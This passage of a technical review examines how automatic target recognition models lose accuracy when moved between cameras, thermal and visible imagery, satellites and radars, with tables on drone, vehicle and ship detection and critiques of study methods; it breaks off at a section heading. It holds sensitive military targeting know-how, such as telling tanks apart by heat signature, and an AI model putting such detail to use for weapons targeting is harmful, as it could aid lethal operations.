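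Thermal cameras also differ in how they turn temperature into brightness. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reviews nine public collections of thermal footage in which drones are the targets. The cameras typically reduce readings of 12 to 16 bits to 8, and most of them readjust the contrast for every frame. If the 256 levels of an 8-bit image are spread evenly over a scene between 10 and 30 °C, a truck 2 °C warmer than the road differs from it by about 25 levels. If the camera then stretches the scale to include an exhaust at 300 °C, the difference shrinks to fewer than two levels. A system that kept the original readings would avoid this loss, because the sensor still measured the truck's warmth.

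Mid-wave cameras usually have cooled detectors that convert photons directly into an electrical signal. According to *Meta-optical Imaging at Thermal Wavelengths* (2024), cooling gives higher resolution but adds a lot to the cost, and mid-wave radiation penetrates humid air better than long-wave radiation does. Most long-wave cameras use microbolometers, uncooled elements that warm up as radiation strikes them. These take about 10 milliseconds to respond, so a moving object leaves a trail on one side. If a camera with 12-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens turns at 0.1 radians per second, the scene moves about four pixels in that time, which is about a fifth of the length of a car 1,000 metres away.

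### The same pictures taken with different cameras and settings

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, used five phones to photograph 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks displayed on a computer screen in a darkened room, then ran the same network on every photo. Accuracy was similar on all the phones, between 59 and 64 percent, but for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures the network was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Two drones with equally good cameras could therefore disagree about many individual vehicles even if their average scores were similar.

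To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues ran raw photos from two phones through two photo-editing programs. Changing only the program switched the network's answer between right and wrong for 14 percent of the pictures. Saving the raw photos in four file formats changed almost 10 percent of the results, while running the network on different phones' processors and operating systems changed less than 1 percent. Raw phone photos may already have been processed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chips. It does suggest that engineers comparing two cameras should examine the software as closely as the lenses.

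A network that Cidon and colleagues retrained on Samsung photos alone gave conflicting answers on the Samsung and iPhone versions of 7.2 percent of pictures. When they added matching iPhone photos and penalised the network for treating the two versions differently, the figure fell to 3.9 percent. Using only ten iPhone photos per class gave 4.2 percent, which is encouraging for a unit that can collect only a few images with its new camera.

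A model's accuracy can also fall when the camera stays the same but its settings or the lighting change. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them with one camera, varying the room lights and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 86.3 percent of the original test photographs correctly. On the captured versions, it averaged 50.2 percent over 27 manual settings and reached 80.1 percent at the best setting, which Baek and colleagues chose after seeing the scores.

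They also retrained ResNet-50 after replacing half of its training images with captures taken at other settings. Accuracy on the test captures rose from 49.6 to 55.8 percent, closing only about a sixth of the gap to the 85.8 percent the network scored on the originals. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from settings so extreme that the images were nearly black or white, which matches the earlier prediction that contrast changes cause mismatch until parts of the image saturate. If so, the average reflects bad exposures more than the difference between two well-adjusted cameras.

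### How the test set-up affects the result

When printed images are rephotographed, the size of the prints can affect accuracy more than the choice of camera. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, along with Lens, a method that picks the camera settings on which the network is most confident. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 images from ImageNet-ES Diverse as prints, in four ways that differed only in print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, average accuracy over 12 model configurations was 53.9 percent for small prints without zoom and 86.3 percent for larger prints. This 32-point gain came from print size, whereas the five phones differed by only 5 points.

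On the original collection, Lens scored 49.0 percent and automatic exposure scored 28.4 percent. In all four new versions, automatic exposure scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than Lens. The sample of twenty images is small, but the reversal shows that a camera comparison is reliable only if it controls for distance, framing and size in pixels. Comparing two side-by-side cameras with different lenses may measure the difference in zoom instead.

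### From one satellite to another

Published cross-satellite tests mostly concern tasks other than finding vehicles. *SwiftGS* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct the height of the ground and buildings from WorldView-3 images. The model's average error was 1.22 metres on WorldView-3 and 1.32 metres on WorldView-2, and the increase across WorldView-2 and GeoEye-1 was 8 to 12 percent. *SwiftGS* attributes the small increase to features that are insensitive to a sensor's colour response. WorldView-2's pixels are about one and a half times as wide as WorldView-3's, which could raise the error by itself. The test included no model trained on WorldView-2, so it cannot separate the effect of wider pixels from the effect of switching to a satellite the model was not trained on.

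Losses may be larger when the satellites record different wavelengths. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) reports that current models pre-trained on satellite images transfer well to new places and dates if the bands match, but poorly to bands and sensors that were not in their training data. The result for new places is better than that of the Atlanta building model tested in Las Vegas, possibly because the pre-training images covered much of the world.

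Training on several satellites can help. *SEnSeI* (2021) describes a network component that accepts different combinations of bands, so that one cloud-detection model can learn from both Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. The model also worked on Landsat 7, PerúSat-1 and Sentinel-3, which it had not been trained on. Models trained on several satellites came close to specialised ones or beat them. Clouds are large and bright, though, so this is weak evidence that the approach would help detect a truck that spans ten pixels.

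Pan-sharpening networks, like recognisers, can fail on images from a different satellite. In *Unsupervised Cycle-consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Pan-sharpening* (2021), three of the networks trained on Gaofen-2 images noticeably distorted the colours and drew abnormal coloured lines when applied to QuickBird images. A recogniser given the sharpened images would face two mismatches, one from the new satellite and one from the sharpening software.

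### From one thermal camera to another

Lenhard and colleagues came closest to a full test grid with two real cameras, using footage from Hamburg of small drones. The cameras, a FLIR with 640 by 480 pixels and an InfraTec with 1024 by 768, both work in the long-wave band. The team trained the detector YOLOv8l on footage from each camera separately and from both together. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.25.

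| Trained on | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |
| Both cameras | 0.692 | 0.619 |

The FLIR-trained model's score fell by 0.166 when it was tested on InfraTec images. The InfraTec-trained model scored 0.690 on those images, higher than the FLIR-trained model had scored on its own camera, so the whole loss came from the mismatch between training and test cameras. The InfraTec-trained model lost 0.076 when tested on FLIR images, where the FLIR-trained model scored only 0.011 higher. The model trained on both cameras reached 0.692 on FLIR images, so they contained enough detail to match the InfraTec-trained model's score on its own camera. Without that result, the 0.011 gap would have suggested that the FLIR images contained less information.

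Some of the asymmetry may come from the recordings. *Drone Detection and Tracking with YOLO and a Rule-based Method* (2025) describes filming with the same two camera models at a university football field and a harbour. The team first filmed with each camera separately, from several viewpoints and partly on different days, and later mounted both on one tripod, but only at the harbour. Lenhard and colleagues trained on harbour footage and tested on campus footage, so if they used these recordings, the best-matched views were in the training set. The InfraTec test set also has only 2,446 frames, many of them consecutive and nearly identical.

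Contrast control caused some failures within a single camera's footage. In one FLIR sequence, the detector lost a drone when the overall contrast jumped, although the drone remained visible. A detector trained on images with varied contrast might have continued to detect it.

Evidence on moving between mid-wave and long-wave cameras is thinner. Ding, Nasrabadi and Fu (2016), in *Deep transfer learning for automatic target classification*, transferred a classifier from mid-wave to long-wave images and reported that their method beat the alternatives. That ranking doesn't show how much of its original accuracy the classifier kept after the change of band. The FLIR ATR collection (unrelated to the Hamburg footage) allows a direct comparison because it pairs images from the two bands, but it has only 461 pairs across seven classes, one of them "unknown" (*FDCT*, 2025). If a researcher kept 30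 percent for testing and a model scored 80 percent, the uncertainty would be about 7 points either way. Each of the nine drone collections in Lenhard and colleagues' review covers only one band, and for four of them the reviewers had to infer the band from the look of the images.

### From ground photographs to aerial images

Most ready-made detectors are trained on ground-level photographs, so applying one to drone video changes the camera, height, angle and scene at once. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector Cascade R-CNN scores about 50 percent lower on VisDrone than on COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. It also reports that Faster R-CNN scores 30 percent lower on TinyPersons, whose images show people a few pixels tall.

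The survey presents these figures as the drop when ground-trained detectors are applied to aerial images without retraining. But its source for the first figure, 50 percent, is a report on the VisDrone contest, and contest entrants normally train on the contest's own drone images. If they did so here, the 50 percent measures how much harder the drone images are, and a detector that had not been retrained would do even worse.

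A newer kind of detector looks for objects that match a text prompt, such as "oil tanker", which could spare a military from collecting labelled images of each target. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them without retraining on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were wrong (F1 of 0.276).

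Grounding DINO scored an F1 of 0.005 when Tsourveloudis prompted it with all 80 category names at once. Its F1 rose to 0.074 when he prompted it with only the categories present in each image, one at a time. He concludes from this 15-fold gain that category confusion is the main bottleneck. But category confusion accounts for little of the total failure, because the detector still found only 3.9 percent of the objects with this help, which no operator could give it in the field. Adding "aerial view of" to the prompts made detections more reliable but cut the share of objects found to 2.3 percent.

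The confidence cut-off may also have lowered the scores. The procedure discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.35, and an unfamiliar viewpoint can reduce the confidence of correct boxes to below a threshold that suits ordinary photographs. Tsourveloudis did not test a detector trained on aerial images, so the results don't show how much retraining would improve the scores.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) comes closer to military use. It tests public detectors, both unchanged and retrained on VisDrone, using newly collected images of people and of civilian and military vehicles. The study merges all vehicles into one class, so the test measures whether a detector can find a tank but not whether it can tell a tank from a bus. It also includes no detector trained on the military images.

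### Why two collections cannot isolate the camera

Two image collections differ in more than the camera. *Generalizable Multispectral Land Cover Classification via Frequency-Aware Mixture of Low-Rank Token Experts* (2025) trained on Gaofen-2 images and tested on images from three other satellites, but each test satellite covered different cities: Chengdu and Shanghai for PlanetScope, Wuhan for Gaofen-1, and Beijing and Guangzhou for Sentinel-2. A poor score on Sentinel-2 could therefore come from its coarser pixels or from the buildings in Guangzhou.

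A detector's score can change with the mix of objects, even if the images are otherwise alike. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of cars and 30 percent of people. In a collection where 80 percent of the objects are cars and 20 percent are people, it finds 78 percent of all objects. If those proportions are reversed, it finds 42 percent.

Labelling rules can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues trained on LRDDv3, a collection filmed from the air with another thermal camera, scored 0.764 on the Hamburg FLIR images, above the 0.625 of the detector trained on FLIR footage. On a stricter measure, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it scored lower, at 0.371 against 0.447. LRDDv3's labellers drew looser boxes around the drones, so part of the apparent loss came from the difference in labelling.

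Filming the same scene with both cameras at the same time removes the differences in place, weather and object mix. One set of labels can then serve both cameras if someone aligns the two views. The phone and screen studies control for these differences with still pictures. The Hamburg footage comes closest with moving targets, but they are small drones filmed mostly from the ground. None of these studies films the same military vehicles with two visible-light cameras and trains a model on each. Judging by the tripod setup used in Hamburg, such a collection need not be expensive. A unit changing cameras could carry the old and new ones on the same aircraft for a few flights, with lenses that put the same number of pixels on the target.

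## Models moved between visible and thermal infrared images

Some drones carry a visible-light camera and a thermal one side by side, and the pilot switches to the thermal camera after dark. The recogniser then receives thermal images instead of visible ones, taken from the same height and angle. Militaries would like to train it on visible images, because labelled ones are plentiful and labelled thermal ones are scarce. The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate has filmed military vehicles with both kinds of camera. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) puts the collection at 600,000 visible and mid-wave infrared images, but reports that only researchers in NATO countries can use it.

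### What carries over

Visible and thermal images both show a vehicle's outline and its position on the road, but thermal images lack the vehicle's colour, its painted markings and the shading that sunlight gives a curved surface.

The effect on a detector varies by type of object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SS-DC*, trained the detector DINO on 5,663 labelled visible images from FLIR-ADAS, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They tested it on 1,144 thermal images from the same collection and compared its results with those of a DINO trained on thermal images. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

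| Object | Trained on visible images | Trained on thermal images | Share of the thermal-trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 32.5 | 45.7 | 71% |
| Car | 58.0 | 82.5 | 70% |
| Person | 39.3 | 77.1 | 51% |
| Sign | 20.1 | 56.2 | 36% |
| Traffic light | 9.2 | 59.6 | 15% |
| Mean (mAP) | 31.8 | 64.2 | 50% |

This order is probably because cars and bicycles have distinctive outlines, whereas signs and traffic lights are recognised more by colour and markings. The thermal-trained detector still scored about 60 on traffic lights, so thermal images contain enough information to find them, and the visible-trained detector failed mostly because its training images didn't match the test images.

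### Losses in both directions

*MiPa* (2024) reports the full grid of results for two collections of paired images. FLIR-Aligned, a subset of FLIR-ADAS, has 4,129 training pairs and 1,013 test pairs. LLVIP has 12,025 training pairs and 3,463 test pairs, taken by surveillance cameras at night and in low light, with only pedestrians labeled. The table gives DINO's scores at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

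| Trained on | FLIR, visible | FLIR, thermal | LLVIP, visible | LLVIP, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 66.1 | 56.6 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Thermal | 56.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 96.9 |
| Both, as separate images | 60.5 | 68.9 | 82.4 | 96.5 |
| Both, as mosaics | 64.8 | 70.4 | 89.1 | 96.8 |

On FLIR, the visible-trained detector lost 9.5 points when it moved to thermal images. The thermal-trained detector scored 13.8 points higher than it on those images, so the loss came entirely from the mismatch between training and test images. The thermal-trained detector lost 13.9 points when it moved to visible images, 9.6 from mismatch and 4.3 from information loss.

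On LLVIP, the visible-trained detector did better on thermal images than on visible ones, presumably because a warm pedestrian stands out at night. The thermal-trained detector lost 30 points on visible images, 24 of them because of mismatch. A second detector, Deformable DETR, showed the same pattern on both collections. A unit that trained its detector only on thermal footage and then switched to a visible camera in poor light could therefore lose much more performance than one that switched from visible to thermal.

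The bottom two rows each show a single model that accepts either kind of image, which a drone that switches cameras would need. Training on a mix of visible and thermal images gave good thermal scores but lowered the score on LLVIP's visible images by 8.5 points. *MiPa* instead divided each visible-thermal pair into small squares and built a mosaic with some squares from each image. A second component pushed the network towards internal features that do not reveal which camera a square came from. This model scored within 2 points of the specialised detectors in every column, but its training requires aligned pairs.

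The size of the loss depends on the network as well as the images. Zhang and colleagues also trained DINO on visible images from FLIR-Aligned, and it scored 37.7 on the thermal images, against 71.7 after thermal training. That 34-point gap is more than twice the one in *MiPa*. Zhang and colleagues extracted features with an older network, ResNet-50, and used half as many training images as *MiPa*, which also counted a rare class, dogs. A better pre-trained network probably removes a good part of the mismatch without any thermal training images.

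*Enhancing Object Detection in Adverse Conditions using Thermal Imaging* (Agrawal and Subramanian, 2019) separates the effect of changing modality from that of changing place. A detector trained on visible images of Indian streets reached an mAP of 0.426 there, 0.264 on FLIR's visible images of Californian streets, and 0.163 on FLIR's thermal images. The new country and camera thus lowered mAP by 0.16, and the switch to thermal images lowered it by a further 0.10. The drop due to modality may be larger, because Agrawal and Subramanian copied the visible images' labels from the thermal ones, and the boxes fitted poorly near the edges of the frame. Their conclusion that nothing transfers is too strong, since the detector still scored 0.265 on cars in thermal images.

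### Military vehicles at long range

The largest published drop in accuracy comes from the US Army footage. *Meta-UDA* (2021) describes a Faster R-CNN detector trained on visible footage of eight vehicle types between 1 and 5 kilometres away and tested on mid-wave infrared footage. Its mAP was 5.2, against 71.4 for the reference detector. It scored 32.2 against 100 at 1 kilometre, and 0 against 26.1 at 5 kilometres. At 1 kilometre, the visible-trained detector scored 81.6 on the BTR-70 troop carrier but only 6.0 on the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun.

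The 66-point gap probably overstates the effect of the mismatch. The researchers kept every tenth frame and used three quarters of these for training and the rest for testing, apparently without assigning each video to only one set. In *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020), each video shows a vehicle driving two full circles, so a test frame may have a near copy in the training set. That would help explain the perfect score at 1 kilometre. The paper also describes its reference detector inconsistently. A table caption implies a test on thermal images, while the text describes training and testing on visible ones. If the text is right, the comparison lacks the score of a detector trained on thermal images, which is needed to separate the effect of mismatch from that of information loss.

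Even with those doubts, the result is a reason not to rely on street scenes. FLIR and LLVIP show large, nearby objects, and *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) notes that most studies of adapting models to infrared use such short-distance scenes. A car in a street view has a recognisable profile, but from directly overhead it is a rectangle perhaps 20 pixels long, so its outline gives a detector less information. The heat pattern also changes, because a warm bonnet that is a thin strip from the side can be the brightest part of the car from above. LLVIP results don't cover vehicles, and its pedestrians are a favourable case for infrared detection, since a living person is always warm and a parked lorry may not be.

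### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new images. *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors* (2024) fine-tuned YOLO-World, a large pre-trained detector that takes text prompts. YOLO-World scored 81.0 on LLVIP's thermal images with no thermal training, and 97.4 after fine-tuning on all 12,025 labelled thermal images.

The detector's score on the everyday photographs of COCO fell from 51.9 to 0.1. It had evidently lost most of its ability to detect people in visible images, as well as the classes missing from LLVIP, which contains only pedestrians. COCO's score averages 80 classes, so an average of 0.1 leaves at most 8 for people even if every other class scored zero. Agrawal and Subramanian found a similar loss. Their detector trained on Indian streets scored 0.341 on visible night images, but one trained on both those streets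 and thermal images scored 0.240, almost the same as one trained on thermal images alone.

A drone with enough memory can avoid the problem by storing both versions of the model and switching between them when it changes camera. *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors* instead leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small network to alter each thermal image before detection. This reached 95.6 on LLVIP by training 3 million weights instead of 77 million, and the COCO score stayed at 51.9. *Modality Translation for Object Detection Adaptation Without Forgetting Prior Knowledge* (2024) takes the same approach. Altering the images helped less when objects were small, so the method may perform worse on aerial images.

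It is less clear how few labels are enough. *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation* (2024) used the Army footage to transfer from labelled mid-wave images to visible ones. It used a network to translate cropped images of ten vehicle types between the modalities without matched pairs, then trained a classifier on the translated images. With no visible labels, the classifier identified 76.6 percent of vehicles in visible images. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the labels raised this to 88.5 percent, and 10 percent raised it to 97.1 percent, compared with 99.3 percent when training used all the labels.

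The visible footage consists of 97 videos of 1,800 frames, so one percent amounts to roughly a thousand images. Because the researchers divided the frames at random, those images probably covered most vehicles, distances and directions in the test. A unit that labelled a thousand frames from a single flight would likely get worse results. The same method reached only 55.4 percent without labels when moved from visible to infrared images of ships, compared with 86.0 percent for a classifier trained on infrared.

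### Teacher-student training

Teacher-student training uses thermal images without labels. Two copies of a detector start from the same training on visible images. One copy, the teacher, marks the objects it finds in a thermal image. The other copy, the student, trains on a distorted version of that image with the teacher's marks as labels, and keeps training on labelled visible images as well. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

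new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α just below 1, the teacher averages over many steps, so one bad batch does little harm. A consistent error does more harm. For example, if the teacher always misses cold vehicles, the student learns to classify them as background.

On FLIR-ADAS, a plain version of this method raised mAP from 31.8 to 41.3. D3T, which has a separate teacher for each modality, reached 43.0. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 48.0, about halfway from 31.8 to the 64.2 of a model trained on thermal images. It divides an image into fine detail, such as edges, and broad patterns of brightness, and learns which parts the two modalities share. A simpler version, which used a fixed filter to treat only the fine detail as shared, scored 46.3, which supports the idea that outlines carry over. Adaptation recovered 73 percent of the loss on cars but 34 percent on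 traffic lights.

On FLIR-Aligned, their detector scored 72.4, slightly above the thermal-trained detector's 71.7. Their detector had learned from labelled visible images as well as thermal ones, so the thermal-trained score is not an upper limit.

Adaptation without labels works much less well when the starting detector finds almost nothing. The method in *Meta-UDA* trains the network to produce similar internal features for both modalities, but on the Army vehicles it raised the mAP only from 5.2 to 9.1. *Region and Sample Level Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Infrared Target Detection* (2025), on aerial images, states that ordinary adaptation between these modalities often makes the detector worse. Its method addresses this by concentrating the transfer on important regions of the image.

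### False thermal images

A translation network learns from pairs of visible and thermal images, then turns other visible images into synthetic thermal ones. The bounding boxes from the visible images still apply if the translation doesn't move the objects. *Thermal-Det* (2026) describes the largest such effort in this report, which converted more than a million captioned visible images to pre-train a detector that takes text prompts.

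The most useful test for drones is by Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained the image translators and a detector, RF-DETR, on three drone collections with long-wave thermal images, mostly taken from heights of 40 to 120 metres. They then tested the detector on thermal images from two other collections: Kust4K, which resembles the training collections, and VTUAV, which was taken from 5 to 20 metres. For each test collection, they added different forms of labelled visible images of its scenes to the training set. The table gives mAP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

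| Added to the thermal training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Visible images, unchanged | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Visible images in grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| False thermal images | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Grey and false thermal images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The false thermal images in the table come from Stable Diffusion, a pre-trained image generator, with an added network that keeps the layout fixed. Turning the visible images grey recovered half of the achievable gain on Kust4K and 30 percent on VTUAV. Much of the benefit evidently came from the scenes, viewpoints and object sizes in the added images, which are the same in visible and thermal images. Translating the images to false thermal added almost nothing over the grey versions on Kust4K and 3.6 points on VTUAV, and using both forms together did better still.

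Translated images can also make a detector worse. A translator adapted from the image generator FLUX.2 sometimes moved vehicles, so their bounding boxes no longer fitted. Adding its images lowered the detector's scores to 46.3 on Kust4K and 21.1 on VTUAV. Shifts in position do the most harm when objects are small.

Every detector in this trial had also trained on real thermal images from drones, so the results don't measure how much performance a model trained only on visible images loses on aerial thermal images. Moving between two thermal collections can also lower performance substantially. The detector trained without added images scored 16.7 points lower on Kust4K and 26.7 points lower on VTUAV than the one trained with real thermal images of the new scenes.

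### Which parts of a vehicle are hot

*ThermalGen* (2025) notes that a visible image does not record heat, so a translator has to infer it from the content of the scene. Given the same picture, Eker and colleagues' translator made the road warmer than the vehicles in some runs and cooler in others.

Training on several translated versions of each image can prepare a detector for different ways a target might look. Adding three random versions of each image instead of one gained 0.1 points on Kust4K and 1.1 on VTUAV. Three versions in the styles of the three training collections gained 3.3 points on VTUAV but lost 0.7 on Kust4K. An older translator that produces only one version of each image did worse than grey images on both collections.

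Guessing a vehicle's heat pattern may be adequate for finding vehicles, the only task Eker and colleagues tested, since they merged all types into one class. Telling types apart is harder. A T-72 tank has its engine at the rear and a BMP-2 infantry carrier has it at the front, so the position of the hot area could help to separate them at long range. A translator can reproduce that difference only if it has learned from real thermal images of those vehicles or similar ones. A commander also cannot learn from a translated image whether a particular tank has been running.

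Night scenes are also underrepresented in the pairs. Eker and colleagues discarded pairs that their software could not align, most often because the visible image was too dark. They kept 23,529 of the 28,439 pairs in DroneVehicle, their largest collection. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) found a gap between day and night thermal images and compared translators trained on each. A translator trained mainly on daytime pairs will tend to produce sun-warmed scenes, although the drone needs its thermal camera most at night. Eker and colleagues suggest adding a limited amount of real thermal footage from the area of use, which would supply some of the missing heat patterns.

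### Detectors that take both images

A drone with visible and thermal cameras can give the detector both images at once, but the second image does not always help. In *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026), Faster R-CNN scored 64.9 on FLIR-Aligned with visible images, 74.4 with thermal images and 73.1 with both. YOLOv5 scored 67.8, 73.9 and 73.0. A standard detector may not learn to ignore a visible image that is too dark to be useful.

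Purpose-built designs do better, but paired visible and thermal images may be just as useful when used only in training. *MiPa*'s detector scored 98.2 on LLVIP with only the thermal image at test time, while the best of the detectors that used both images scored 97.5. Training this way suits a small drone that has a thermal camera but no room for a visible-light one.

Most comparisons on vehicles seen from the air use the DroneVehicle dataset, which *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) introduced. *FoCal* (2026) lists detectors that take both visible and infrared images, with an mAP of 77.1 for one from 2024 and 81.2 for one from 2026, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The labels can matter as much as the detector's design. When *EGM-Det* (2026) corrected DroneVehicle's labels and retrained the same detector on them, its score rose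 from 80.4 to 85.6, a larger change than the 4.1-point difference between the 2024 and 2026 detectors.

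## Models moved between radars and from optical images to radar

The drone radar used for ATRNet-STAR recorded the same vehicles in two bands and four polarisations, and a model moved between bands or polarisations lost little accuracy. Moving to a different radar also changes the resolution and processing, and usually the location. Public tests of moving models between satellites use ships, partly because researchers can label ships in an image by matching them to ship-tracking records. Liu and colleagues warn that these labels contain errors.

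### Ships seen by two satellites

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two collections of radar ship images in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. OpenSARShip comes from the European satellite Sentinel-1, with a resolution of about 20 metres, and FUSAR-Ship from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, at about 1.5 metres. A 150-metre cargo ship spans about 100 resolution cells in FUSAR-Ship and seven or eight in OpenSARShip. They used the three classes that both collections contain (cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats). They took six networks that other teams had pre-trained on large image collections, froze the weights, and trained only a small classifier on top.

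The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of ships identified correctly in each class, averaged over the three classes. A model that called every ship a cargo ship would score 33.3 percent.

| Network | Pre-trained on | FUSAR-Ship to itself | FUSAR-Ship to OpenSARShip | OpenSARShip to itself | OpenSARShip to FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARDet-100K | Labelled radar images | 73.4 | 36.8 | 53.2 | 32.0 |
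| SAR-JEPA | Unlabelled radar images | 58.3 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 30.5 |
| DOFA | Several kinds of sensor | 56.6 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 31.6 |
| SSL4EO | Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical | 57.5 | 39.7 | 38.2 | 33.0 |
| Scale-MAE | Optical aerial and satellite images | 50.9 | 30.7 | 38.7 | 33.1 |
| Prithvi | Optical satellite images | 47.2 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 |

The SARDet-100K network lost about 37 points when its classifier moved from FUSAR-Ship to OpenSARShip. A classifier trained on OpenSARShip scored 53.2 on that dataset, so about 16 of the 37 points came from mismatch and about 20 from information loss. In the opposite direction, the loss came entirely from mismatch, because the FUSAR-Ship images support a score of 73.4 but the classifier trained on OpenSARShip scored 32.0 on them, no better than guessing.

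The split between mismatch and information loss is only approximate because the two collections contain very different proportions of ship types. FUSAR-Ship has 148 tankers and 785 fishing boats, while OpenSARShip has 1,825 tankers and 139 fishing boats. (Awais and colleagues' table swaps the counts for these two classes, but only the counts given here reproduce their accuracy figures.) Three of the six networks scored higher on OpenSARShip after training on FUSAR-Ship than after training on OpenSARShip itself. With Prithvi, the classifier trained on FUSAR-Ship found 59 percent of the OpenSARShip fishing boats, while the one trained on OpenSARShip found 8 percent, most likely because its training set had so few. A balanced training set might therefore raise the 53.2 figure and shrink the apparent information loss.

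Liu and colleagues list both collections as C-band, a wavelength of about 5.6 cm, so a difference in band can't explain the losses. Resolution probably explains much of the information loss. The SARDet-100K network identified 82 percent of tankers at 1.5 metres after training on at most 148 tanker examples, but only 29 percent at 20 metres, even though it had about twelve times as many examples at that resolution. Details that separate a tanker from a cargo ship, such as deck cranes and pipes, are smaller than a 20-metre resolution cell.

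Training on FUSAR-Ship images coarsened to 20 metres would have tested the effect of resolution directly, apart from the difference in speckle, but Awais and colleagues did not do this. Other possible causes of the mismatch include the class mixture, the processing, the viewing angle and the size of the image crops, which is 512 pixels in FUSAR-Ship and ranges from 9 to 445 in OpenSARShip.

Prithvi's classifier, trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSAR-Ship, recognised 99.8 percent of cargo ships, no tankers and 0.3 percent of fishing boats. Its overall accuracy was still 64.5 percent, because 64 percent of the test ships were cargo ships. It had scored 73.1 percent on OpenSARShip, so an evaluator who had only these two figures would see a moderate loss of about 9 points and could miss that the classifier had never learned to tell the types apart.

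The networks' confidence scores were poor at detecting unfamiliar ship types. Awais and colleagues left tankers out of the FUSAR-Ship training set and tested whether low confidence would identify them as unfamiliar. The best of the six networks gave a tanker lower confidence than a ship of a familiar type only 42.5 percent of the time, so its confidence was, if anything, higher for tankers. Measuring how far an image's internal features lay from the average of each known class worked far better, at 87.9 percent, but the same measure did no better than chance on tankers in OpenSARShip. A method that detects an unfamiliar ship type in one satellite's images may therefore fail on another's.

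### Vehicles seen by three airborne radars

In *SED-FOD*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on vehicles in images from three Sandia National Laboratories radars. FARAD-X works at a wavelength of about 3.1 cm, MiniSAR at 1.8 cm (Ku-band) and FARAD-Ka at 0.8 cm. All three have a resolution of 0.1 metres and similar viewing angles, so differences in resolution cannot explain any loss in performance.

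YOLOv5 detectors trained on one radar and run unchanged on another scored an mAP of 19 to 26 percent at an overlap threshold of 0.5, which is very low given that they only had to find any vehicle. For a detector moved from FARAD-X to MiniSAR, Yang and colleagues' adaptation method raised the score from 22.5 percent to 47.2 with one labelled image from the new radar, 69.0 with five and 73.6 with ten. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same ten images reached 47.7. In three of the four moves they tried, fine-tuning on a single image made the detector worse than no adaptation.

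Ten images recovered 51 points of the loss from FARAD-X to MiniSAR, so at least that much came from mismatch. Each image is a crop about 51 metres wide from a larger scene. If crops from the same car park were in both the adaptation set and the 70-image test set, a unit that labelled ten crops from one flight and then flew somewhere else would gain less. Yang and colleagues gave no score for a detector trained on a full MiniSAR training set, so the information loss is unknown.

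Here too, the change of band is probably not the main cause of the failure. FARAD-X and FARAD-Ka both imaged the densely built University of New Mexico in 2015, while MiniSAR imaged the suburban surroundings of Kirtland Air Force Base in 2005. Detectors trained on the two FARAD radars did about equally badly on MiniSAR, although one radar has a longer wavelength than MiniSAR and the other a shorter one. In ATRNet-STAR, moving from X-band to Ku-band over the same ground lowered scores by a few points, while moving to new settings lowered them by more than 70. Training a detector on FARAD-X and testing it on FARAD-Ka would have nearly isolated the effect of the band, since the place and season nearly match, but Yang and colleagues did not report that test.

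### Why a photograph and a radar image don't line up

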